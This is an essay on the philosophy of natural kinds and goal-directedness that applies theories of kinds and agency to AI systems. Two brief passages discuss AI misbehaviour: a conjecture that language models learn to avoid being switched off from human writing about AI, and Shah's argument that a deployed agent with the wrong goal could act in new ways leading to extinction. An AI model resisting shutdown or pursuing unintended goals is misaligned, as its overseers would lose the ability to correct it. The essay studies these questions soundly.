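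They find a similar problem when a kind's properties change with circumstances. Solid gold and molten gold have different properties, and so do an organism's early and late stages. If a kind is just a stable cluster, why should two different clusters belong to one kind? The natural answer is that one underlying process produces both, but that answer reintroduces causes.

Slater could reply to the first criticism that experience with other insects is enough. Complex organs found in one member of an insect species have usually turned up in the rest, so the gears probably will too. Onishi and Serpico answer that the gears might instead mark a separate kind within the same larger group. Slater's reply would also depend on a long record with similar things, which biologists have for insects but someone studying a new sort of machine lacks. Without such a record, knowing what produces the observed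 properties would be especially useful, and a list of correlations would be a weaker guide to untested properties.

### Networks and trajectories

Khalidi still explains kinds by causes, but without appealing to mechanisms or homeostasis. In his diagrams, points stand for properties and arrows lead from causes to effects. A natural kind is a point, or a group of properties sharing a point, that leads to many other properties, directly or through other points. For gold, that point contains the atomic number 79 and a suitable mass number. Arrows lead from it to the size of the atom and the energy needed to remove its electrons. Colour, lustre and melting point come further along and appear only in large collections of atoms under certain conditions.

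This account covers both gold and horses. It allows for a property that works like an essence because many others depend on it, and for the looser networks found in biology. It also explains why a chemist can predict gold's behaviour at a new temperature, which a list of gold's usual properties would not explain.

Onishi and Serpico object that the same causes can be diagrammed in several ways. If property *A* produces an effect when it occurs with either *B* or *C*, one person may draw a single point for "*A* with *B* or *C*", and another may draw separate points for "*A* with *B*" and "*A* with *C*". Both diagrams are correct, but the first seems to contain one kind and the second two. Khalidi might reply that a kind corresponds to the primary properties, on which the rest depend, but deciding which properties are primary again seems to require a purpose. For example, uranium-238 decays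 into thorium-234, so the properties of that thorium are effects of what happened to the uranium, yet thorium is surely a kind in its own right.

Onishi and Serpico conclude that any way of sorting things into kinds by their causes will depend partly on human interests. They do not think this makes the kinds unreal, because whether a classification serves a given purpose depends on the world.

A different problem arises when members of a kind differ from each other in regular ways. A peacock has a long train and a bright blue neck, while a peahen is mostly brown. A queen ant and a worker ant differ even more. Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen, in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005), object that Boyd's emphasis on similarity cannot account for such stable differences within a species. They propose to start from how traits are distributed across the whole population. *Informationally-Connected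 Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* defends the cluster theory by using information theory to redefine what it means for properties to occur together. For example, an observer who sees a peafowl's long train can expect a blue neck, and one who sees a plain brown back can expect neither a long train nor a blue neck. The properties carry information about each other even though no bird has them all.

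The members of a kind can also change as they grow, as Onishi and Serpico noted. A caterpillar has more in common with a worm than with the butterfly it will become. In a 2025 paper on PhilSci-Archive, Davide Serpico and Francesco Guala proposed that kinds are shared trajectories through time. On a view like this, the caterpillar and the butterfly belong together as stages of one path that other members of the species also follow. Similarly, patients with the two forms of multiple sclerosis may have similar symptoms on a single day, and only the course of the illness over several years shows that one has periods of recovery and the other does not. Classifying something by its trajectory would require observing it more than once or knowing how such things normally develop.

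### Cognition as a cluster

Philosophers have applied Boyd's theory to several psychological categories, including intelligence and mental disorders, and some have extended it to agents and free actions. In 2015 the philosopher Cameron Buckner used it to explain what cognition is. He began with the tests that comparative psychologists use to decide whether cognition or some simpler process produces an animal's behaviour. For example, if an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares also chooses the larger of two circles, this suggests that it has learned more than a response to particular shapes. Another test is whether an animal can hold back a habitual response when the situation changes.

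Buckner takes cognition to be the kind of process that tends to produce the whole cluster of these signs, including signs psychologists have not yet discovered, so no single sign defines it. An animal can therefore fail one test and still have cognition, or pass one without having it. The theory also gives psychologists a reason to use many tests. If there is such a kind, success on some of them should make success on the others more likely.

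That expectation depends on the cause that keeps the signs together. Suppose engineers train a program on thousands of pairs of shapes until it always chooses the larger one. It now passes a test that was informative about animals, but the training may have produced this one ability without any of the others. To know what else to expect of the program, researchers would have to test it on tasks it was not trained on, or find out how it chooses.

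## Categories that depend on the purposes of those who use them

Several philosophers who explain kinds by causes concede that a researcher's purpose can decide where one kind ends and another begins. The concession is small if the purpose only selects one real grouping from many, and large if the purpose is all that holds the grouping together. Chakravartty (2022) warns that the rival accounts of kinds all tend to be realist about something, which philosophers often mistake for realism about the categories themselves. For example, two people can agree on the height of every hill in Scotland and still disagree about whether anything except human choice makes some of them mountains.

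### Many real groupings

The philosopher John Dupré claims that there are "many equally legitimate ways of dividing the world into kinds", a view he calls promiscuous realism (quoted in Wilson 1996, *Promiscuous Realism*). Biologists put broccoli and Brussels sprouts in one species, *Brassica oleracea*, but cooks need to tell them apart. Carpenters group trees by their timber, sometimes putting together trees that botanists separate. Dupré thinks that all these people are tracking real similarities and differences, and that their purposes only determine which ones they attend to.

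Wilson suggested a compromise in which different areas of biology need different principles of classification, but each organism still has one correct classification. In a reply also called *Promiscuous Realism*, Dupré (1996) agrees that microbiology and ornithology might be very different sciences, but denies that this is enough to restore a single scheme. Among some organisms, ancestry and reproductive isolation don't provide enough sharp divisions for biologists' ordinary work, so biologists have to add a criterion that is arbitrary with respect to ancestry.

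Critics object that if every classification is legitimate, creationists' categories are as good as those of evolutionary biologists. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, replies that creationists are trying to classify the same organisms as biologists and do it badly, because their categories don't help explain or predict what those organisms are like. Cooks classify for a different purpose, so their categories don't compete with those of biologists.

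Promiscuous realism requires more than different trades using different words. Each classification must pass Mill's test, so a carpenter who sorts planks by smell and grain should be able to predict something further, such as which planks will resist rot. There must also be no single classification that would do all the jobs equally well.

### Whether every useful grouping is a kind

If cooks and carpenters have natural kinds, then perhaps everyone does, and "natural" adds nothing to "kind". Magnus takes this worry seriously because his own account is almost as liberal as Dupré's. He holds that a category is a natural kind for a field if science in that field cannot succeed without it. The category must help researchers predict and explain things in that field better than other categories would.

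Usefulness alone would be too weak a condition for being a natural kind. The essentialist T. E. Wilkerson argued that "table" supports no predictions, because a table might be made of rotten wood or of steel. Magnus answers that he puts hot soup on the table in his department's lounge and expects the table to stay up, though he does not know what is under the laminate. Even the objects in an arbitrary collection have something in common, so the collection will support a few predictions.

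The requirement that a category be indispensable to a particular field excludes most of these collections. Epidemiologists need to distinguish species of mosquito to explain how malaria spreads, but they don't need to distinguish species of tuna, even though tuna of the same species also resemble one another. Magnus suggests that the study of what people keep in their pockets might have no natural kinds, because no way of sorting keys and lint would be both useful and hard to replace.

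He does accept that baking may have natural kinds. The American television cook Alton Brown classifies baked goods by how the cook mixes them. In muffins and pancakes, baking soda reacts with acid to make bubbles. In scones and pie crusts, small pieces of solid fat melt in the oven and leave bubbles behind. Brown reports that his cheesecakes were poor until he realised that a cheesecake is a custard pie and began to treat it as one. Brown's categories helped because they fit the chemistry better than the usual names do. But a chef who invents a dish and a way of classifying it at the same time can make almost any classification work, so the one the chef chooses isn't indispensable.

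Meerkats give the same alarm call for snakes, predator droppings and meerkats from other groups. A biologist who wants to explain why meerkats gather when they hear this call needs a category for whatever prompts it, although someone who studies reptiles has no reason to group cobras with jackal dung. Magnus accepts that this category is a natural kind for the study of meerkats in their habitat, and that it would not be one if meerkats had never existed. He denies that astrologers' belief in constellations makes them natural kinds in the same way, because constellations fail the test of indispensability.

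These replies show that Magnus's account isn't trivial, but they also mean that no one can answer "Is this a natural kind?" without naming a field. The answer is also hard to establish, because one has to try doing without the category. If safety researchers could predict the behaviour of AI systems just as well from separate measures of planning and persistence, "agent" would not be a natural kind for their field, even if they used the word often.

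### Groupings that people make

Conventionalists go further and hold that we choose the grouping itself. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) compares changing categories, on this view, to changing the side of the road people drive on, which makes the arrangement different but no better. Constellations fit this description, since sailors could have joined the stars into other figures and navigated just as well. Defending conventionalism about another category would require showing that people could draw its boundary elsewhere without losing any ability to predict or explain.

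Many scientific categories would not pass that test. Doctors once believed that childlessness caused a range of symptoms in women, including delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath, and some concluded that these women had a disease called hysteria. Childlessness turned out not to cause this set of symptoms, and doctors abandoned the category. If diseases were whatever doctors agreed to call diseases, there would have been no mistake to correct.

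A more careful view is that kinds depend on people's purposes rather than their decisions. On this view, the natural kinds are the categories that best serve our aims, and we can be wrong about which ones do. But Franklin-Hall points out that if people's only aim were to pick out three particular ceiling fans and one geranium, those four objects would be a natural kind, which is hard to believe.

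Counting only scientific aims avoids this result but not all similar ones. Animals of different species that live in the same place can have similar patterns of tooth wear. If biologists cared only about the effects of tooth wear, they might classify animals into groups that cut across species, and those groups would be the natural kinds.

Franklin-Hall objects to the realist view that nature alone determines which kinds are natural, a view these examples might seem to support. She argues that scientists' categories depend partly on what they want to explain. She cites the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had been more interested in how fast reactions go, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. If our interests could easily have been different, the realist needs to explain why those interests happened to lead us to nature's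 own kinds.

The success of science by our own standards does not prove that our interests are the right ones, though a realist might argue that it does. A scientist fascinated by every detail, and another who noticed only the coarsest patterns, could each use categories that seem odd to us and still predict what they wanted to predict. This argument is strongest against someone who believes in a single correct classification. It has less force against Dupré, because if there are countless real groupings, it takes little luck to find one of them.

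### Categories that different inquirers would share

Franklin-Hall's position lies between realism and conventionalism. She identifies natural kinds with the categories that serve us well and would also serve most inquirers whose aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. She calls these categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them.

Such bottlenecks exist partly because properties occur in clusters. A scientist studying hooves and another studying digestion may both need the category "horse", because the same animals have the hooves and the digestive system. Bottlenecks also exist because some things have a role in many systems. Neurons release chemical signals in response to signals from other neurons, and this helps to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals. Researchers who study quite different behaviour will therefore all find the category "neuron"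 useful.

Constellations are not bottlenecks, since people who grew up with different constellations would be better served by their own. But Franklin-Hall admits that we decide how different from us an inquirer can be and still count. The stranger the inquirers we include, the fewer categories qualify as bottlenecks. On her account, natural kinds are therefore fairly but not completely objective.

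If researchers with different questions had arrived at the same category independently, that would be evidence for a bottleneck. Economists, zoologists and engineers all speak of agents, but they may have borrowed the word from one another or from ordinary speech. It would be stronger evidence if each group had to draw the same boundary to solve its own problems. Franklin-Hall adds that many inquirers who differ from us will live in the future, so a natural kind should also remain useful as scientists' interests change.

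John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, expects a much wider range of learners, with many different kinds of mind, to converge on roughly the same abstractions. By an abstraction he means a summary that leaves out most of the detail. He explains this natural abstraction hypothesis in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. He expects the shared abstractions to be mostly the ones humans already use, and he thinks agency is one of them.

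His reason is that little information about a thing travels far. Objects directly affect only what is near them, so any influence on something distant has to pass through everything in between. If a water bottle is surrounded by a series of larger and larger shells, information about the bottle has to cross every shell to reach an observer outside, and noise destroys some of it on the way. According to Wentworth's "telephone theorem", only information that passes almost perfectly from shell to shell is still relevant at a great distance.

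A bottle contains an enormous number of atoms, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Someone who wants to pick it up needs those six numbers and can ignore the movements of the atoms. If other learners receive the same few facts about the bottle, they have reason to summarise it in the same way.

Wentworth also appeals to how quickly children learn words. A child can learn "apple" from one or two examples, although there are an astronomical number of ways to divide all possible images into apples and non-apples. If the child had no prior tendency to favour some divisions over others, she would need far more examples than anyone could give her. This is good evidence that children start with such a tendency. But they all have human brains, so their quick learning isn't evidence that a very different learner would share the tendency.

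The interviewer raised the problem of whales, which people once classified as fish and biologists now do not. Wentworth replied that natural categories can overlap and have unclear edges. Whales resemble fish in body shape, but classifying them as mammals is more useful for studying their metabolism and genes, which account for more of what biologists want to know. This is close to Franklin-Hall's test of whether a category serves many purposes.

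Still, she uses agreement among inquirers to define natural kinds, whereas he predicts this agreement and tries to derive it from how information spreads. His prediction could be false. The theorem describes what information survives, and Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. Convergence may also depend on what a learner can detect and what it is trying to do. An engineer can judge from the pressure of a gas whether a tank might burst, but someone trying to locate a particular molecule would need other information.

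One way to test the hypothesis is to look for the same abstractions inside neural networks of different designs. Two language models might share our categories only because both learned them from human writing. Agreement between systems trained on data from cameras or other instruments, without human labels, would be much stronger evidence.

### Dropping or splitting a word

Eliminativists think we should abandon some categories altogether. Franklin-Hall calls Hacking and Goodman natural kind "nihilists" because they reject the notion of naturalness and speak only of relevant and irrelevant kinds. A more limited eliminativism applies only to particular words. Doctors dropped "hysteria", for example, and scientists have sometimes kept a word but split its old meaning in two.

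Heat and temperature are a case of this sort, since they are two quantities easily mistaken for a single one, hotness. Suppose a cup holds a quarter of a litre of tea at 95°C and a bath holds a hundred litres of water at 38°C. The tea has the higher temperature, but as both cool to a room temperature of 20°C, the bath gives the room nearly a hundred times as much heat.

Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black showed that heat and temperature don't always rise together, even in a single substance. Melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same. If you mix a kilogram of water at 80°C with a kilogram of water at 0°C, you get water at about 40°C. If you use a kilogram of ice at 0°C instead of the cold water, the ice melts, but the resulting water is only at about 0°C. Someone with a single notion of hotness would find this baffling. Once scientists had separated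 heat from temperature, they could measure how much heat it takes to melt a kilogram of ice, or to warm a kilogram of iron by one degree.

The case for this split was that the two quantities vary independently and that scientists could state new laws once they distinguished them. Vagueness or disagreement about a definition would not have justified it. An eliminativist about agency or self-awareness would need similar evidence. If the abilities covered by one of these words nearly always occurred together, dropping the word would make it harder to infer one ability from another.

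### Categories that change their members

Hacking noticed that people can change because others have classified them, and that the classification may then have to change too. He called such categories interactive kinds. Allen, in *Kinds behaving badly*, lists multiple personality disorder, autism and problem drinkers as examples. Copper, by contrast, conducts electricity whatever chemists write about it. Hacking later gave up the term "interactive kinds" because of his doubts about natural kinds in general, but he still accepted that these feedback loops occur.

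Members of a category need not know how others have classified them. A child with autism who doesn't speak may not understand the diagnosis, but it can lead others to treat him differently or send him to a special school, which may change him. Khalidi argues that the loops are not limited to humans. When breeders recognise a pedigree breed, they select dogs that fit its description. If inbreeding then causes a disability, they may broaden the description so they can breed the disability out.

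The philosopher Rachel Cooper objected that Hacking had not shown that classification causes the changes, since people might have behaved the same way without it. Hacking had argued that people can act intentionally only under some description, so a new classification makes new actions possible. Cooper imagined a man called Ug, who lived before language and banged flints together. Ug could intend to make music rather than fire without having a word for either. Allen replies that Ug must still be able to tell music from fire, so he needs a classification even if he doesn't need words. She also argues that humans can affect their own categories in ways that dogs cannot, since a person may wrongly believe he has the features of a kind or pretend to have them.

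Language models might also belong to an interactive kind, though this is conjecture. Suppose many people write that AI systems try to avoid being switched off. A model trained on their writing may learn to behave that way when playing the part of an AI system. People then report this behaviour, and the next model trains on the reports. Neither model would need to represent itself as an AI system, just as a dog doesn't need to know its breed. A model that did might also apply the descriptions to itself, perhaps wrongly, which would be closer to the human cases.

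Cooper's objection applies here too, because the models might have tried to avoid being switched off for some other reason, such as having been trained to complete tasks. Researchers could investigate this by training two otherwise similar models, one with the writing about AI and one without it, and comparing their behaviour. If the writing makes a difference, testers should be careful about projecting from one model to the next, since their own published results may affect how the next one behaves.

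## Goal-directedness as pattern, interpretation or mechanism

Goal-directedness is probably the easiest part of agency to find in a machine, but people use the term in three ways. Some philosophers of biology mean a pattern in how a system behaves. For Daniel Dennett, a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behavior by treating it as if it had goals. Psychologists who study animal learning usually mean something inside the system that represents outcomes and what leads to them. All three notions apply to a person planning a journey, but they give different results for a marble in a bowl, a thermostat, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient and a chess engine.

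### A pattern of behaviour

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in identifying two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity is the tendency to find such a path from many starting points. An *E. coli* bacterium near a lump of sugar shows both. It swims straight for a while, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again, and its straight runs last longer when they take it into more concentrated sugar. On average it moves towards the sugar, wherever it starts and even though currents deflect it.

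Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both marks, persistence and plasticity, into measurements. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by comparing the length of the system's route with a straight line from the same starting distance. Reaching the goal is not sufficient evidence of goal-directedness, because even a particle wandering at random on a flat surface will get there eventually. They tried the measures on bacteria in a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient. The two marks were partly independent, so goal-directedness may have several components, as intelligence may. Both marks are matters of degree, and Lee and McShea set no threshold for counting a system as goal-directed.

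A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there if someone flicks it. It therefore has both marks of goal-directedness. Many philosophers take this as proof that the definition is too broad. Nagel excluded such cases because the marble has no parts that respond to changes in one another. The biologist Ernst Mayr used a separate term, "teleomatic", for processes that result only from the laws of nature. Babcock and McShea instead accept that such cases are goal-directed. They call a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, though with hardly any agency, because gravity directs it entirely from outside.

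The other cases have the pattern too. A thermostat and its boiler bring a room back to twenty degrees from fifteen or eighteen. A strong chess engine reaches winning positions from many starting positions, although its opponent tries to prevent it. A person whose usual road is closed finds another way to work. These systems differ in how large a disturbance they can withstand; for example, a marble does not come back if someone pushes it over the rim.

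The pattern can depend on a system's surroundings as much as on the system itself. Dung beetles carry their dung away from the pile in a straight line, guided by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters fitted them with small shields that hid the sky, they could no longer find their way. Someone who had measured their persistence only in the open would have wrongly predicted that they would stay on course. Babcock and McShea grant that their own theory, on which a larger field directs the thing inside it, does not predict whether a given thing will be goal-directed in a given field. Predicting that requires knowledge of the thing's internal mechanisms.

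### A way of predicting

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second is to assume it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. The third, the intentional stance, is to work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and to expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. A chess player cannot follow the millions of calculations an engine makes, but she can predict that it will capture a queen she has left undefended.

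We can say that a marble wants to be at the bottom of the bowl, but this adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity, and it doesn't let us work out how long the marble will roll back and forth. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold gives correct predictions, but so does knowing what thermostats are for. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a limiting case of a believer. "It wants sugar" summarises a bacterium's movements over several minutes but doesn't help predict its next tumble. Attributing beliefs and desires to chess engines and people makes their behaviour far easier to predict.

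*Goal attributions in biology* asks whether statements that attribute goals to living things are literally true. If not, they might reflect an anthropomorphic bias that biologists should remove, or be a heuristic worth keeping. Dennett's 1991 article *Real Patterns* suggests a position between literal truth and mere heuristic. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them. For example, a grid of ten thousand dots might form ten black and white stripes, with a hundred dots the wrong colour. The description "ten stripes, with errors in these places" is shorter than a list of all the dots, and it would be accurate even if nobody had noticed the stripes.

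Dennett thought that beliefs and goals are patterns of this sort in behaviour. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They could predict the exact sounds he would make to order some shares, but they would not see that countless other sounds, or a letter, would have led to the same purchase, and so they would miss something real about him. But Dennett also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same noisy data, each treating different parts of it as errors, and that nothing might settle which description was right.

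His view therefore treats goals as real whatever causes them, which makes it similar to the accounts on which a kind needs only a stable cluster of properties, whatever produces it.

### A mechanism that represents outcomes

On the third notion, a system is goal-directed if it represents an outcome, represents what would lead to that outcome, and uses both to choose what to do. The marble represents nothing. The thermostat's setting arguably represents a temperature, but no part of the thermostat represents the boiler's effect on the room. Its wiring just turns the boiler on when the room is cold. The bacterium's internal chemistry registers whether sugar is increasing, but there is no reason to think it represents what another tumble would achieve. A typical chess engine generates the positions that could follow from each legal move, scores them, and uses the scores to pick a move. People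 often do something similar, but they also act out of habit, as a woman who has just changed jobs may do when she drives to her old office by mistake.

Representation also helps explain how people can pursue goals that don't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people can be directed towards the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. No signal from the Grail can correct a searcher's course, which is a problem for anyone who explains goal-directedness by feedback from the goal. A representation of the Grail can guide the search even if the Grail doesn't exist.

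Habits and goal-directed actions can look exactly alike. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment, now known as outcome devaluation, that tells them apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones, so each group came to dislike one food. Finally they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

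These rats had never received food they disliked for pressing the lever. The experimenters delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not have learned from new results. They must have combined their knowledge that pressing produced the pellets with their new dislike of them. The following year, Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing after the devaluation. Their pressing had become a habit that the lever triggered whether or not they still liked the pellets. Before the devaluation, an observer who measured only persistence and plasticity might have found no difference between the two groups.

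Computer scientists have built programs of both sorts using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards that depend on what it does. Suppose a program has learned that turning left in a maze earns ten points and turning right earns five. The programmer then places it directly at the end of the left arm, where it now receives no points, and returns it to the start. A "model-free" program has stored a value for each turn, and its value for "left" is still ten, so it goes left again. A "model-based" program represents where each turn leads, and uses this to calculate that turning left now earns nothing. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* asks whether this is the psychologists' distinction under another name. The two distinctions match closely on devaluation, although psychologists identify goal-directed control by a behavioural test and programmers identify a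 model-based program by how it works.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, whereas systems trained by supervised learning, which compares each output with a correct answer, are not. Both learn to give particular outputs for particular inputs, so both satisfy the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to what an output leads to. It can train a robot to turn its camera to find an object it will need later, because the movement changes what the robot sees next. A program that learns to label photographs is not trained to choose labels for their later effects.

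The model-free maze program is an agent by Butlin's criterion, even though it fails the devaluation test. A program that searches ahead through a model of its surroundings arguably also acts for reasons, since its predictions explain what it does. Language models are not clearly agents or non-agents by Butlin's criterion, because developers usually train them first to predict text and then partly by reinforcement.

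The mechanism may not divide neatly into knowledge and desire. Reinforcement learning normally has one component that describes the state of the world and another that rates how desirable that state is. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that the two arise together from an agent's goal and depend on each other. If so, a researcher who searched a goal-directed network for a model of the world and a separate set of values might find neither.

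### Changing the effects of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. An experimenter can apply this definition without looking inside the system. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

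Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse sets off right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. If it sets off left, its chance is 0.30.

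Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, with *q* = 0.1. Setting off left then gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of reaching it. Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the cheese where it was and make the floor so slippery that *p* = 0.25. The mouse again does better by setting off left, because it will probably slide right. If the mouse changes its policy in each case, after enough trials to learn what has changed, then its policy depends on the effects of its actions.

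Two further checks show what the mouse is after and whether its movement is a decision. First, the experimenter delivers the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Second, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice of direction have no effect on anything, including its position. If the movement is a decision, the mouse should then stop responding to changes in the cheese's location.

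The second check excludes the marble because it responds to the slope under it, not to where rolling will take it. Tilting the bowl changes the marble's direction, which might look like a change of policy, but the marble would roll that way even if someone were going to put it back in the same place whichever way it went.

The thermostat fails more simply. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training has stopped, the program will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining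 would have produced a different policy.

A chess engine that searches ahead will choose different moves as soon as someone gives it new rules for the knight, but an engine that only looks up moves in a stored table will not. A bacterium's rule for tumbling seems to be like the stored table, since its genes largely fix the rule and natural selection can change it over generations.

Kenton and colleagues' test is more demanding than one that asks only whether a system would act differently in a different situation. If a gazelle had jumped left, for example, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* treats such facts as the mark of purposive behaviour, and finds the same mark in amoebae and white blood cells, which hunt by quite different means. A thermostat has it too, because it would have kept the heating on for longer on a colder day, so Fulda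 counts thermostats as purposive, though he says their goals come from their designers. Kenton and colleagues also ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. This is closer to the devaluation test, which changes what the result is worth.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in her model. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will appear to be its goal.

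### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper defines a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is zero for completely random behaviour.

Suppose cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To find the mouse's score, we first assume its goal is to get the cheese. A goal-directed system may be clumsy, so we then consider every possible success rate and, for each, take the most random policy that achieves it. "Maximum entropy" refers to this choice of the most random policy, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and competence. Of these policies, the one that best predicts the mouse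 also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

We measure how well this policy predicts the mouse by the average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves. This is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin-toss guess would give ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options.

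A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because knowing which moves lead to the cheese would predict its behaviour just as well. A marble that always rolls towards the centre of a bowl also gets the maximum score, if we treat its direction as a choice between left and right. Both score this high because the measure compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, not with the best physical explanation. It therefore leaves out part of Dennett's idea, since he denied that the intentional stance was worth taking towards things that simpler explanations already predict.

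MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff along one edge and a wind blowing towards it. The more often a policy moved at random, the lower it scored. When they enlarged the target area, even the best policies scored lower, because more policies could now reach the target and reaching it was weaker evidence of aiming at it.

They also warn that the score depends on the goals one considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would tell us little. The score also depends on the situations in which the system was observed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places. A supposed goal may predict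 behaviour well in one setting only because it happens to correlate with the real one. To address this, they suggest testing how the system behaves when someone changes its circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do.

### Predicting new behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a related objection in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a forum post that explains agency in Dennett's terms. A central argument about AI risk predicts that a system will behave in a new way once deployed, and that this will lead to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, we still need to know why the stance will keep working, since we have only seen it work in circumstances that did not involve human extinction.

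The problem resembles Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Every test a system has passed may fit both "it pursues this goal" and "it pursues this goal in tests like these", which differ only in untested cases. Shah concluded that the argument for AI risk needs something else, such as details of how the system works, measured trends, or knowledge of what training tends to produce.

jbkjr replied that we can require an intentional description to predict behaviour in new circumstances too. To build such a description, we would want it to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which means making further assumptions about the system's design and how it learns. On this view, the intentional stance still explains what people mean by "agent", and so makes clear what the further evidence has to establish. Shah agreed. The reply saves Dennett's account of the concept, but it leaves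 the work of supporting new predictions to the mechanism.

A defender of Dennett could add that we often project successfully without knowing a mechanism. People rightly expected copper to conduct electricity before anyone had discovered electrons. If a chess engine has won thousands of games, mostly from positions nobody had played before, that is good evidence that it will do well in the next new position. But all these positions belong to the same game. A person desperate to win would also object if someone began to pack away the board. Although "it wants to win" describes the engine's moves very well, its record gives us no reason to expect it to object to being switched off.

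So the behavioural pattern is projectible over a narrow range. We can expect a system to go on reaching the same outcome despite disturbances like those it has already overcome, but we learn little else about a marble or a bacterium from knowing that they share the pattern. Lee and McShea hope to find out through measurement what causes persistence and plasticity and what accompanies them. If they succeed, the pattern may support more inferences than it does now. With the intentional stance, we can also predict how a system will reach its goal in unfamiliar situations, but we can't tell from the stance where those predictions will fail.

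The mechanism is projectible over the widest range. If we know that a system chooses by representing outcomes and what leads to them, we can predict that it will change its behaviour when an outcome loses its value or an action acquires a new effect. This holds for both rats and model-based programs, although they have almost nothing else in common. The predictions are reliable only while the representations control behaviour, and in Adams's heavily trained rats they no longer did. They also cover only what the system represents. An ordinary chess engine, for example, represents pieces and squares but not a power switch.

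## Whether agency is one kind

A thermostat, a bacterium and a person planning a journey are all directed at a goal in some sense, but few people would say all three act. Agency is one kind only if the things that act share something that lets us draw conclusions about one of them from what we know about another. Some philosophers think all living things share it. Others think "agent" covers several abilities that happen to occur together in adult humans.

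### What infants detect

Sims (2019), in *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*, argues that the concept of an agent refers directly, as "gold" does on Kripke and Putnam's theory. His first premise is that infants detect agents with an unconscious mechanism. This mechanism uses a "proto-concept", a simple forerunner of the adult concept, which picks out agents without describing them. His second premise is that the adult concept still refers to whatever the proto-concept did. If he is right, we should find out what agency is by studying agents, not by analysing what we mean by the word.

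That would change how philosophers argue about action. On the causal theory, an action is a bodily movement that someone's beliefs and desires cause. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Philosophers treat such cases as a problem for the theory because we feel that no action took place. Sims points out that this feeling would be a weak objection to an empirical theory of what actions are.

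There is some evidence for the first premise. In 1998 the psychologists Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey reported that one-year-olds followed the "gaze" of an unfamiliar furry object if it had a face, or if it had beeped and flashed in response to them. Infants use a few simple cues to treat some things as agents before they can say what an agent is.

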